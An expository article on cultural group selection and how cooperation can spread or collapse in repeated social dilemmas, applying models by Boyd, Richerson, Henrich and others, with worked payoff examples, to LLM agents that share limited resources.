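# Cultural group selection and cooperation among AI agents

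## Repeated dilemmas and two ways of learning to play them

Cultural group selection is a theory of how cooperation spreads among people. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson did most to develop it. Human groups differ in their norms, and they argue that groups with cooperative norms tend to outcompete others. Those norms then spread as the successful groups replace other groups or other groups copy them. Most of the evidence for and against the theory comes from human societies.

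A similar problem now exists among machines. Companies and private users give tasks to *LLM agents*, agents whose decisions or strategy come from a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-trained neural network behind today's chatbots. Many of these agents draw on the same resources. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an online service with a limit on its traffic and many AI assistants using it, each for a different user. An assistant that sends requests as fast as it can serves its own user best, but if too many do this, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants don't know one another and have no way to agree on limits. They also act too fast for their users to approve each request, so a user can realistically oversee only the agent's *policy*, the learned or written rule that maps what the agent has seen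 to what it does.

Whether competition and copying between groups could sustain cooperation in a case like this depends first on what happens inside a single group. Theorists study that with a few simple games.

### The games

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. From best to worst, a player's possible outcomes are defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. Since defecting gives a player a better outcome against either choice, two self-interested players both defect and get their third-best outcome, although both would have got their second-best if they had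 cooperated.

The donation game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma with only two numbers in it. A player who cooperates pays a cost c and thereby gives the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

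Defecting saves c in either column. With c = 1 and b = 3, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing.

In each round of the public goods game, each of n players has one unit and either contributes it to a common pot or keeps it. The pot is multiplied by k and split equally among all players, including those who put nothing in. If n_c players contribute, each contributor ends the round with k·n_c/n, and each defector with the same amount plus the unit it kept. A contributor gets back only k/n of its own unit, so a player ends up with more by keeping it whenever k is smaller than n. The group gets back k units for each one contributed, so everyone is better off under full cooperation than under full defection whenever k is larger than 1. The examples below use k = 2, as Willis and colleagues do in their experiment with LLM agents. Full cooperation then gives each player 2 per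 round and full defection 1, whatever the size of the group.

### What repetition changes

These payoffs give players no reason to cooperate in a single round, but repeated play can, because a player's choice in one round may affect what the partner does later. Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the two often cooperated.

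The simplest strategy of this sort is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose another round follows each one with probability d, so that a game lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average. In the donation game, two tit-for-tat players always cooperate and earn an average of (b − c)/(1 − d) each. A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Constant defection therefore brings no advantage in a population of tit-for-tat players as long as (b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b, which simplifies to d ≥ c/b.

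This condition only covers a population that already cooperates. A population of constant defectors is stable too, since a lone tit-for-tat player loses c in the first round of every game and never recovers it. Which of the two outcomes a population reaches depends on where it starts. Let x be the share of tit-for-tat players and let pairs form at random. A tit-for-tat player expects x(b − c)/(1 − d) − (1 − x)c, and a constant defector expects xb. Tit-for-tat does better when

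x > c(1 − d) / ((b − c)d).

The right-hand side is the *threshold share*: the share of cooperators above which cooperation grows in a group and below which it shrinks.

The threshold share can vary a great deal between games that look alike. With c = 1 and d = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average. Tit-for-tat is stable whether b is 3 or 1.25, because d exceeds c/b in both cases (0.33 and 0.8). But when b = 3, the threshold is about 6%, which a population might reach by accident. When b = 1.25, it is about 44%, so nearly half the population has to be cooperating before anyone benefits from joining.

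A *high-defection dilemma* is a repeated dilemma in which most agents start by defecting and cooperation survives only if a large share of agents already cooperate. The game with b = 1.25 is a high-defection dilemma if most of its players start by defecting. The term is not standard in game theory, and this working definition gives no exact figure for "large".

The starting point also matters in the human case. In *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) note that contingent cooperation appears to be very rare among other primates, especially in sizeable groups, so human ancestors very likely began without it. In their view, an explanation has to show how cooperation could spread while it was still rare, as well as why it is stable once it exists.

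They think this is fairly easy for pairs, because cooperators need only meet one another somewhat more often than chance, as relatives do. The donation game supports this, at least when b is large. If a rare tit-for-tat player meets another in a fraction r of its games and a defector in the rest, it does better than the defectors once r exceeds about 5% for b = 3. For b = 1.25 the threshold is about 29%, which would be hard to reach through chance encounters between relatives.

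### Why large groups are harder

The biologist Richard Alexander argued in 1987 that reciprocity could explain complex human societies as well as cooperation in pairs. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2002), Richerson, Boyd and Henrich reply that most formal models make this doubtful, but they concede that some version of his idea is perhaps the most plausible alternative to their own.

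Boyd and Richerson had studied the problem themselves in a 1988 paper, *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups*. In their model, reciprocators cooperate in the first round and keep cooperating if enough of the others cooperated in the previous round. In larger groups, this strategy had more difficulty spreading when it was rare, and it benefited less from cooperators' tendency to be grouped together.

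Part of the reason is that retaliation in a group can't be aimed at one player. In a pair, a tit-for-tat player withholds help only from the player who defected, but a player who stops contributing to a public good hurts everybody, including fellow cooperators. In the version of the game that Willis and colleagues use, players also can't tell who defected, because they see only how many others contributed.

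A worked example shows how much group size matters. A large population plays the public goods game with multiplier 2 for 20 rounds, in randomly formed groups of n. Some players always defect. The rest, a share p of the population, are *conditional cooperators*, agents that cooperate only as long as enough of their partners do. Here they are as strict as possible: they contribute in the first round and stop for good after any defection.

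Now put each type in turn into the same seat, with the same n − 1 partners. In the first round the conditional cooperator gives up one unit and gets 2/n of it back, so it falls behind the defector by 1 − 2/n. What happens next depends on the partners. If all of them are conditional cooperators too, the group keeps contributing and everyone earns 2 per round where they would otherwise have earned 1. Over the remaining 19 rounds that is a gain of 19. If even one partner is a defector, everyone defects from the second round on, and the two types earn the same from there. The chance that all n − 1 partners are conditional cooperators is p^(n−1). On average, then, conditional cooperators beat constant defectors only if

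19p^(n−1) > 1 − 2/n.

The table gives the share p at which this happens, with the same calculation for a game ten times as long.

| Group size | Threshold share, 20 rounds | Threshold share, 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 14% |
| 8 | 63% | 45% |
| 16 | 81% | 70% |
| 64 | 95% | 92% |

In every row, full cooperation earns each player the same income, twice that of full defection, but the chance of being in a group with no defectors changes. If nine in ten players in the population are conditional cooperators, a player in a group of 64 has about one chance in 760 that all 63 partners are conditional cooperators too. Playing for longer helps a good deal in a group of four but hardly at all in a group of 64.

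If anything, the comparison favors cooperation, because it leaves out more strategic defectors. When players know the number of rounds, one who contributes 19 times and defects in the last round earns more than the conditional cooperators around it.

Conditional cooperators need not be this strict, of course. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente let them continue as long as a fraction θ of the group cooperated in the round before, and ask how alike the members of a group must be for such a strategy to spread from rarity. They measure likeness by relatedness, R, which is 0 when groups form at random and 1 when every group contains a single type. For large groups and long games the required value is roughly

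R ≈ −ln(1 − θ) / [ln((T − 1)v_θ / (−v_0)) − ln(1 − θ)],

where T is the number of rounds, v_θ is a cooperator's net gain per round when the threshold is just met, and −v_0 is its loss per round when it cooperates alone. Suppose the gain and the loss are equal and the game lasts 100 rounds. With θ = 0.1 the strategy needs a relatedness of about 0.02. With θ = 0.4 it needs about 0.10, and with θ = 0.8 about 0.26.

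These figures are more favorable to cooperation than the 1988 result. The older models formed groups whose members had a fixed relatedness to one another. When groups exchange a few migrants, if two members share an inherited strategy, the others are more likely to share it too, so groups with enough cooperators for cooperation to start form more often than in those models.

But strategies that tolerate many defectors tend to settle into a stable mixture in which most members of the group contribute nothing. Boyd and colleagues give the example of public radio in the United States, which relies on voluntary contributions from a small fraction of its listeners. They take this as a sign that near-universal cooperation depends on punishing defectors, not on reciprocity alone.

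Another objection to the 1988 paper concerns the all-or-nothing response. In a talk entitled *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Takezawa called the paper's argument premature because the result changes significantly when players gradually adjust their contributions to the average of the others. Takezawa and Price (2010) published the analysis under the same main title. The objection has force because a lone defector among gradual responders reduces cooperation slowly instead of ending it at once.

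But a defector also loses less when retaliation is slow. Suppose players can contribute any part of their unit, and one constant defector joins 63 others in the 20-round game. Each of the 63 matches the average contribution of the other players in the previous round. The defector earns about 54 in total, compared with 40 if it had cooperated. The game would have to last about 100 rounds before defecting stopped being the better choice. Gradual reciprocity may well sustain cooperation in big groups that stay together for a long time, but it seems of little use in short games.

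### Learning from one's own payoffs and learning from others

So far the comparison has been between average earnings, but agents usually see only their own outcomes and perhaps those of a few others. How behaviour changes in a group depends on which of these they act on.

*Individual learning* means changing one's behaviour in response to one's own payoffs. For an LLM agent this can happen through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new examples or rewards. In a public goods game with 64 players, a contributor gets back one thirty-second of its unit, so an agent that tries both actions sees the gain from keeping the unit in the same round. Any damage this does to later cooperation appears over many rounds, mixed with the effects of the other 63 players' choices, so a learner would have to be quite far-sighted to connect that damage to its own choice.

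People seem to have the same problem. Richerson and colleagues report that in repeated experiments with common property, the first defections lead to more, until contributions approach zero. Contributions hold steady when players can punish defectors.

The alternative is to learn from others. *Payoff-biased imitation* means copying another agent with a probability that rises with how much better that agent did. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, write the probability as

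½[1 + β(w_m − w_f)],

where w_m is the payoff of the agent that might be copied, w_f is the learner's own payoff, and β sets how much the difference counts. With equal payoffs the learner copies half the time. With β = 0.5 and a model that earned 0.4 more, it copies 60% of the time. Willis and colleagues use an S-shaped curve in place of the straight line, but the idea is the same.

Copying success sounds like a sensible way to learn, and for many skills it is. In a social dilemma it spreads defection. Take a group of four in the 20-round public goods game, with three strict conditional cooperators and one constant defector:

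- The cooperators earn 20.5 each and the defector earns 21.5, so anyone who copies the best-paid member copies the defector.
- Once all four defect, they earn 20 each, half of the 40 that each member of a fully cooperative group would earn.

This is true of mixed groups of any size. All members receive the same part of the pot, so the defector is always ahead by the unit it kept in the first round. The threshold shares in the table offer no protection here because they are based on averages over the whole population, including groups in which everyone cooperates. An agent that compares itself only with members of its own group never sees those groups. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness in pairs, because it never earns more than its partner, even though it can do very well on average.

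*Conformist imitation* means copying the most common behaviour with a probability higher than its share of the group, regardless of payoffs. For example, an agent that copies the majority of three randomly chosen others will cooperate about 78% of the time if 70% of a large group cooperates, but only about 22% of the time if 30% does. Conformity therefore strengthens whatever behaviour is already common, so it strengthens defection in a high-defection dilemma.

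In *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013) modelled populations that use both payoff-biased and conformist copying. In a one-shot social dilemma with a group of 30, payoff-biased copying alone made cooperation less likely to take over than random copying did, whatever the starting number of cooperators. Adding enough conformity allowed cooperation to persist once most of the group had adopted it, but did not help it spread that far. Molleman and colleagues conclude that conformity on the whole hinders the evolution of cooperation.

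An agent might also imitate members of other groups. If the group of four with one defector had a neighbouring group made up entirely of conditional cooperators, its members would see agents there earning 40, while the highest earner in their own group earned 21.5. Payoff-biased imitation would then favour cooperation. Boyd and colleagues argued in 2011 that human norms spread partly in this way, provided that learning within groups is strong enough, relative to mixing between them, to keep the groups different.

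In a high-defection dilemma, imitation between groups may not be enough to restore the cooperation that is lost through learning within groups. A single convert in a group of four defectors loses half a unit in the first round and gains nothing afterwards. With the strict strategy, all four would have to convert together. Until they did, anyone comparing payoffs within the group would still see defectors earning the most.

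## What cultural group selection is and how to measure it

In *cultural group selection*, a learned behaviour spreads because groups where it is common do better than groups where it is rare. This can happen even if agents give something up by adopting the behaviour.

Cultural group selection requires that groups differ in what their members have learned, and that these differences affect how well the groups survive, grow or attract imitators. A fashion that spreads from town to town just because people like it doesn't qualify, since the towns that adopted it early did no better as groups.

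### From Darwin to Boyd and Richerson

Charles Darwin had much the same idea. In the 1874 edition of *The Descent of Man*, he wrote that high moral standards give a man little or no advantage over others in his own tribe. But he expected a tribe to be "victorious over most other tribes" if many of its members helped each other and put the group's welfare before their own. Boyd and colleagues, who quote the passage in their 2011 paper, think Darwin overlooked that competition between tribes can favour morality only if something keeps the tribes different from one another.

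Biologists later became wary of such arguments. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams attacked a naive version in which animals act for the good of their group or species. By the end of the 1970s anthropologists were wary too, according to Henrich's *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation* (2003). Henrich thinks they were wrong to extend the objection to culture, because the main obstacle to group selection on genes is much weaker there. The economist Friedrich Hayek anticipated some of the cultural argument, and Boyd and Richerson developed it into mathematical models from the 1980s on.

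### Three routes from one group to the rest

*Group replacement* means that a failed group disappears and copies or members of a successful one take its place. The failed group's members may die, or they may scatter and join other groups, in which case only their norms are lost. In a milder version, no group goes extinct, but one grows faster than its neighbours, as early farmers probably did at the expense of hunter-gatherers. Henrich thinks this kind of growth takes millennia. For replacement through conflict, he cites an estimate, based on data from New Guinea, that a beneficial trait takes 500 to 1,000 years to spread everywhere.

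*Group-level imitation* means that agents in one group copy the behaviour of another group because that group does better. Henrich expects this to be the fastest of the processes he discusses, taking decades or centuries.

However, it matters whether imitators compare groups or individuals. *When groups attract* (2026), a theoretical paper about agents that belong to several groups at once, considers imitation guided by the success of groups, by the success of individuals, and by a mixture of the two. It cites earlier theoretical work in which imitation guided purely by group success favoured cooperation the most. This is probably because an agent that copies the highest earner in a mostly cooperative group will often bring defection back to its own group, whereas one that copies a typical member will bring back cooperation.

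*Selective migration* means that agents leave groups that do badly and join groups that do well. This spreads the successful group's norms only if newcomers learn them. Newcomers who keep their old habits bring defection into the group whose cooperation attracted them.

### Two processes that are easy to confuse with it

The term "group-level imitation" sometimes means copying inside one's own group. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen, 2025) models two large populations whose members play the same public goods games together but copy only members of their own population. Players can also stay out of the game for a fixed payoff. When everyone can copy everyone, the shares of cooperators, defectors and non-players cycle. When players copy only within their own population, the shares can settle, provided no single strategy dominates either population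 at the start.

But the overall long-run share of cooperators is no higher than before. That makes sense, because nobody in the model compares the two populations and neither can replace the other. A group's success has no effect, so this isn't cultural group selection.

In *genetic group selection*, groups also compete, but children inherit the relevant behaviours through genes. Migration weakens this process. Henrich imagines two groups of equal size, one of altruists and one of egoists, that exchange 5% of their members each generation. The altruistic group does better at first, but after about 40 generations the two groups are practically the same. Nearly all the variation is then within the groups, where egoists do better than altruists.

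Cultural differences can survive this because people don't learn only from their parents. An egoist's children carry their parent's genes wherever they grow up, but they may pick up the norms of the group around them. If they tend to copy the majority, the two groups can stay different even with a steady flow of migrants.

### The Price equation

Whether cooperation spreads depends on a contest between what happens inside groups and what happens between them. George Price published an equation in the early 1970s that separates the two. For agents that copy without errors it reads

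w̄Δx̄ = Cov(w_j, x_j) + E[Cov(w_ij, x_ij)].

Here x_ij is 1 if member i of group j cooperates and 0 if it defects, and w_ij is that member's payoff, which determines how many copies of its behaviour appear in the next round. The averages for group j are x_j and w_j, and those for the whole population are x̄ and w̄. Δx̄ is the change in the overall share of cooperators. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together, and E is the average over all groups.

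In words:

change in cooperation × average payoff = advantage of cooperative groups over other groups + advantage of cooperators over defectors in their own group.

In a one-shot social dilemma, the second term is negative because defectors always earn more than the cooperators around them. Cooperation spreads if the first term is large enough to outweigh it. The full equation has another term for changes during copying, such as errors. The equation applies to culture as well as genes, and Henrich points out that the "copies" don't have to be exact or discrete. Only the amount of influence an agent's behaviour has on what others do later matters.

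Suppose two groups of agents are the same size, with 80% cooperators in one and 20% in the other. Each agent's payoff is 1 plus 0.5 times the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.1 if it cooperates. Agents then produce copies in proportion to their payoffs.

- In the first group, cooperators earn 1.3 and defectors 1.4, so the share of cooperators falls from 80% to 78.8%.
- In the second group, cooperators earn 1.0 and defectors 1.1, so the share falls from 20% to 18.5%.

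Yet cooperation rises from 50% to 51.7% in the whole population. The average payoff is 1.32 in the first group and 1.08 in the second, so the first group produces 55% of all copies, and most of these are cooperators. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

It doesn't happen if the groups are more alike. With 60% cooperators in one group and 40% in the other, the same payoffs reduce overall cooperation from 50% to 48.3%. The Price equation shows where the difference comes from:

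| | Groups at 80% and 20% | Groups at 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between groups | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average variance within groups | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Between-group term | +0.036 | +0.004 |
| Within-group term | −0.016 | −0.024 |
| Sum | +0.020 | −0.020 |
| Change in cooperation (sum divided by 1.2) | +1.7 points | −1.7 points |

The costs and benefits are the same in both columns. Only the distribution of cooperators over the groups has changed.

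### How different the groups have to be

*F_ST* is the fraction of the inherited variation in a behaviour that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if every group has the same mix of behaviours and 1 if each group is uniform but the groups differ. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced it in 1949 for genes, and researchers now use it for culture too. In the example, the total variance is 0.25, so *F_ST* is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 for the groups at 80% and 20%, and 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 for those at 60% and 40%.

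To see how large F_ST must be, write b for the benefit (0.5 in the example) and c for the cost (0.1). Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, give the derivation in their supplementary materials, and it takes only a few steps:

1. A group's average payoff is 1 + (b − c)x_j, so the between-group term is (b − c) times the variance between groups.
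2. Inside a group, cooperators earn c less than defectors, so the within-group term is −c times the average variance within groups.
3. The two variances add up to the total variance. The sum of the two terms is therefore b times the variance between groups minus c times the total variance.
4. Dividing by the total variance gives b·F_ST − c, which is positive if F_ST > c/b.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton found this condition in 1975. In the example c/b is 0.2, so cooperation spreads in the first case (0.36) and declines in the second (0.04). A single round of the public goods game with multiplier 2 has b = 2 and c = 1, so half of the variation would have to lie between groups for cooperation to spread. That is a lot, although Beheim and Bell note that F_ST in human populations is generally much larger for culture than for genes.

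The condition applies only to the next round of copying. If the groups at 80% and 20% keep growing in proportion to their payoffs and never mix, overall cooperation peaks at about 59% after eight rounds. By then F_ST has fallen to 0.19, and cooperation then declines toward zero because defectors are still gaining in both groups. Migration can reduce F_ST just as quickly. In Henrich's two groups with 5% exchange, migration alone lowers F_ST from 1 to below 0.2 in eight generations.

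How norms spread also affects F_ST. When members of a failing group imitate a successful one, the two groups become more alike, and F_ST falls unless every member of the failing group converts. Cooperation can last only if something recreates the differences between groups or keeps them from disappearing.

#### Repeated games

The threshold c/b also assumes that cooperating has the same cost and the same benefit whatever the others do. This isn't true of repeated games, in which a tit-for-tat player gains more from cooperating when there are other tit-for-tat players around. Beheim and Bell extend the condition to pairs of cooperators who get an additional payoff, here written s. It becomes

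F_ST > (c − s·x̄) / (b + s(1 − x̄)).

In the repeated donation game, s is what two tit-for-tat players each earn after the first round, or (b − c)d/(1 − d), where d is the probability of another round. Take the high-defection version with b = 1.25, c = 1 and d = 0.9. For a single round, F_ST would have to exceed 0.8. With repetition, s is 2.25, and the requirement depends on how common tit-for-tat already is:

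| Overall share of tit-for-tat players | F_ST required |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.04 |
| Above 44% | None |

The last row is the threshold share for a population without groups. Below it, differences between groups can still allow tit-for-tat to spread, since a population with few tit-for-tat players overall may have groups in which they are common. The conditions for cooperation to spread are therefore much easier to meet with both reciprocity and group structure than with either alone. But the calculation is for pairs, and reciprocity is much weaker in large groups.

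A high F_ST doesn't always help either. Beheim and Bell show that greater differences between groups can slow the spread of beneficial behaviour in some games where a mixture of behaviours works best.

### Groups that split

F_ST describes a population at one moment, so a complete model has to explain where the differences between groups come from. The theoretical biologists Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak offered a simple model in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006). Their population has m groups with at most n members each. Members play the donation game within their group, and those with higher payoffs have more offspring, who stay in the group. When a group grows past n members, a random member usually dies. Occasionally the group splits in two instead, and another random group disappears.

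Traulsen and Nowak found that this favours cooperators if

b/c > 1 + n/m.

"Favours" here means that a single cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over the whole population than it would be if payoffs made no difference. The result assumes that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, that groups are large and numerous, that they rarely split, and that nobody migrates between them.

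Because groups rarely split, a new type usually either dies out in its group or takes it over before the group divides. Cooperators are at a disadvantage within a group, and taking over is harder for them in larger groups. Once a group consists only of cooperators, it grows faster and splits more often than groups of defectors. This advantage between groups matters more when there are more groups.

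For example, suppose groups have up to 20 members. With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition holds if there are more than 10 groups. With b = 1.25 and c = 1, there must be more than 80. Even then, a cooperator is unlikely to take over. The condition only requires its chance to be higher than that of a type with no effect on payoffs, which is 1 in 2,000 with 100 groups of 20.

Migration makes the condition stricter. Traulsen and Nowak add a term z to the right-hand side, the average number of migrants that a group sends out during its lifetime. If b/c is 1.25, z has to be below 0.25, which means fewer than one migrant in every four group lifetimes. In this model, a little migration is therefore enough to defeat group selection when cooperation brings only a small benefit. The model assumes group replacement and inherited behaviour, and cooperation might survive more migration if agents learned local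 norms on arrival.

### One process or two?

Many biologists would describe all this in terms of *kin selection* rather than group selection. In kin selection, a gene for helping spreads because the relatives who receive the help often carry the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, this happens when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the helper and those it helps. If r stands for F_ST, this is the same inequality as F_ST > c/b.

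The example of two groups with 80% and 20% cooperators shows why. The average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators, and the average defector in one with 32%. The difference is 0.36, which equals F_ST. Living with more cooperators raises a cooperator's average payoff by 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 relative to a defector's, and cooperating lowers it by 0.1. Cooperators therefore have an average payoff of 1.24 and defectors 1.16, which again leads to 51.7% cooperation in the next round, without any comparison between groups.

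Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) made this argument against Traulsen and Nowak in *Group selection and kin selection: two concepts but one process*, deriving all the results of the 2006 model from kin selection theory. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner add that kin selection is preferable in practice because its methods are more tractable and produce models that are easier to apply to specific cases.

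Traulsen and Nowak regard group selection as a distinctive process that operates in everything from the first cells to national economies. The agents in their model don't recognise relatives or treat them differently. Cooperation spreads because whole groups divide and disappear, and describing the process in terms of kinship de-emphasises those events.

Henrich takes a middle position. He treats kin selection, reciprocity and group selection as labels for different assumptions, any of which can be analysed with the Price equation. His example is tit-for-tat in a population with equal numbers of three kinds of pair (two tit-for-tat players, one of each type, and two defectors). The between-group term is 0.167 times the number of rounds, and the within-group term is −0.33. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if pairs play more than two rounds, entirely because of differences between pairs.

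The mathematical case for equivalence seems strong, at least for models like these, but it doesn't imply that family ties explain cooperation among unrelated people. Boyd and colleagues use "relatedness" to mean how well one group member's behaviour predicts the behaviour of the others. In their models of rapid cultural change, most of this similarity doesn't come from common descent. Under either description, one still has to explain why cooperators keep ending up with other cooperators, and Henrich thinks a theory should be judged on how plausible that explanation is.

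### The three premises

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's own explanation rests on three assumptions, which they set out in 2011:

1. **Many norms can be stable.** Reciprocity, reputation, signalling and punishment can sustain a vast range of behaviours, from cooperation to "ruthless spite". Conformist learning can reinforce them.
2. **Learning is fast relative to mixing.** Cultural adaptation is much quicker than genetic adaptation, and strong enough compared with migration to keep neighbouring groups different.
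3. **Competition between groups favours beneficial norms.** Learned behaviours spread if they make a group better at competing with others.

The first premise departs from the example with 80% and 20% cooperators, where defectors had higher payoffs in every group, so cooperation was bound to decline eventually. A *stable norm* is a behaviour that gives each member of a group the highest payoff once most members follow it. If cooperation is a stable norm, the within-group term of the Price equation no longer reduces it in groups where it is already common.

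Henrich illustrates this with two imaginary groups of early humans, one that communicates by gesture and one by voice. In either group, a newcomer does best by communicating like everyone else, so both systems are stable. But speech works in the dark and leaves the hands free, so the speaking group may do better in the long run. Competition between groups then only has to select among norms that are already stable within each group.

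The theory needs the second premise because stability alone doesn't keep groups different. Whether they stay different depends on how strong learning is relative to the *mixing rate*, the share of a group's members, or of the individuals they imitate, who come from outside the group. Boyd and colleagues have used simulations to test this balance and the spread of beneficial norms under the third premise.

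The third premise covers anything that helps a group compete. Henrich's examples of norms that can spread through conflict include heroism, patriotism and the belief that foreigners are villainous, as well as economic cooperation.

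## Whether learning keeps groups different enough for good norms to spread

How long groups stay different depends partly on the kind of behaviour, and partly on the balance between learning and mixing.

### Self-sacrifice and stable norms

Some behaviours put an agent at a disadvantage no matter how common they are. Cooperation was one of these in the two groups that started at 80% and 20%, so the difference between the groups couldn't last. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* argues that cultural differences can withstand migration if something stabilises behaviour within each group. For self-sacrifice, only punishment or conformity can do this.

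A stable norm supports itself once it is common. A lecture by the Cultural Evolution Society gives a simple case, in which agents meet in pairs within their group and follow either norm A or norm B. The baseline payoff is 1. Two followers of A each gain δ from coordinating, but a follower of A who meets a follower of B loses h. Anyone who meets a follower of A also gains g, whichever norm they follow themselves. If a share p of the group follows A, the expected payoffs are

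A: p(1 + δ + g) + (1 − p)(1 − h)

B: p(1 + g) + (1 − p).

A has the higher payoff when p > h/(δ + h). With δ = 1 and h = 0.5, the threshold share is one third. A tends to take over the group above this threshold and disappear below it.

The benefit g cancels out of the condition because followers of both norms receive it. It therefore gives nobody a reason to switch, so a group that follows B won't change to A just because everyone would be much better off under A.

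Tit-for-tat has the same structure in the high-defection version of the repeated donation game (b = 1.25, c = 1, d = 0.9). If a share x of the group plays tit-for-tat, a constant defector earns 1.25x on average over a whole game, and a tit-for-tat player earns 2.25(x − 0.44) more than that. Cooperation is therefore a stable norm when more than 44% of the group plays tit-for-tat, and the difficulty is spreading it from one group to the next.

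### Weak and strong copying

Boyd and colleagues used payoffs of this form in their 2011 simulations. If a share x_i of group i follows norm A, the payoffs are

w_B = 1 + g·x_i

w_A = 1 + s(x_i − x̃) + g·x_i.

Here x̃ is the threshold share, g is the benefit A brings to everyone in the group, and s sets how much an agent gains by following A when the group is above the threshold or loses when it is below.

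Each round has three steps:

1. Every agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching norms for no reason.
2. Agents interact within their groups and receive their payoffs.
3. Each agent meets a model, someone it might copy. With probability m the model comes from another group, chosen at random, and otherwise it comes from the agent's own group. The agent copies the model with probability ½[1 + β(w_m − w_f)], the same payoff-biased rule as before.

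In the first simulation there are 500 groups of 100 agents, and 2% of models come from outside. The threshold is 50%, and g is zero. Half the groups start with everyone following A, and the other half with everyone following B, so relatedness starts at 1. (For groups of this size, relatedness is about the same as F_ST.)

With weak copying (β = 0.01), relatedness soon fell to about 0.2, and most groups ended up with a mix of both norms. With strong copying (β = 0.5), relatedness stayed at about 0.8. Most groups followed mainly A or mainly B, because copying kept pushing each group back toward its own majority.

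Group size also matters much less when copying is strong. Under weak copying, members resemble each other mainly because they happen to have copied the same person, directly or through others, which is less likely in a large group. Relatedness is roughly 1/[nm(2 − m)] for groups of n agents. With 2% mixing (m = 0.02), that is 0.25 for groups of 100 but only 0.025 for groups of 1,000. Under strong copying, the norm agents copy depends on which does better locally, and this doesn't change with group size. In the simulations, relatedness remained high even in groups of 10,000.

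Suppose the groups are large, half lean toward A and half toward B, and the threshold is 50%. They stay different only if βs is more than about twice the mixing rate, a ratio that designers of AI agents might be able to influence. Copying within a group moves its share of A, x, away from 50% by about βs·x(1 − x)(x − ½) per round, while copying outsiders moves it back by about half the mixing rate times its distance from 50%. With 2% mixing, βs has to exceed 0.04. Boyd and colleagues set s to 0.1, so weak copying gives a βs of only 0.001.

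This calculation also suggests a misprint in the settings for strong copying. With β = 0.5 and s = 0.1, large groups would settle at about 71% and 29%, which gives an F_ST of only 0.18. Boyd and colleagues also describe the increase in β from 0.01 to 0.5 as twentyfold, although it is fiftyfold. Their later simulation uses β = 1 and s = 0.2, which would put the groups at about 95% and 5%, with an F_ST of 0.8. The contrast between weak and strong copying still holds, but keeping groups different may require stronger copying than the printed values.

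Strong copying also keeps groups different only if each norm benefits its followers where it is common. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024) models groups without that condition. Agents choose a value on a scale, such as how much to contribute to a public good. They conform to their group, but they learn more from those whose behaviour suits the environment, and they all share a bias toward certain values. Whatever its earlier traditions, each group ends up between the value that suits the environment and the value that the bias favours, so groups in the same environment become alike.

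Groups did keep their own traditions when agents earned more by behaving in a way that was typical of their group and set it apart from others, provided the shared bias wasn't too strong. That model is about markers of membership, such as dress or accent, so it supports the argument about cooperation only indirectly. But both results suggest that for groups to stay different, the benefit of following a norm has to come from its being the local one.

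### Why a good norm can get stuck

Suppose copying is strong and a single group has adopted a norm that benefits all its members. They earn more than agents elsewhere, so outsiders who meet them are likely to copy them. But Boyd and colleagues found that when agents draw their outside models from all groups at random, the norm remains common in the first group and rare everywhere else.

The donation game shows why. Let β be 0.1, and suppose one group plays tit-for-tat while the other 499 always defect. Players in the tit-for-tat group earn 2.5 per game, and players in the other groups earn nothing. A defector who meets a player from the tit-for-tat group copies it 62.5% of the time. But the new tit-for-tat player then plays against defectors in its own group and loses 1 in every game. When it next meets a defector from its own group, it switches back 55% of the time, whereas a defector who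 meets it copies it only 45% of the time.

The strong learning that protects cooperation in one group also protects defection in all the others. A large group of defectors would switch to cooperation if enough of its members converted at about the same time. With these payoffs, about 1.8% of its models, the agents its members learn from, would have to come from the cooperative group. If agents take 4% of their models from outside their own group and choose them at random, only about 0.008% of their models come from the cooperative group.

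A high F_ST doesn't help here, even though tit-for-tat should be able to spread when rare in this game once F_ST exceeds 0.29. That threshold assumes that a group with twice the average payoff produces twice as many copies. When agents compare themselves mostly with members of their own group, the group's success hardly affects who copies whom. The copies that do reach other groups arrive one at a time, which is when they do worst.

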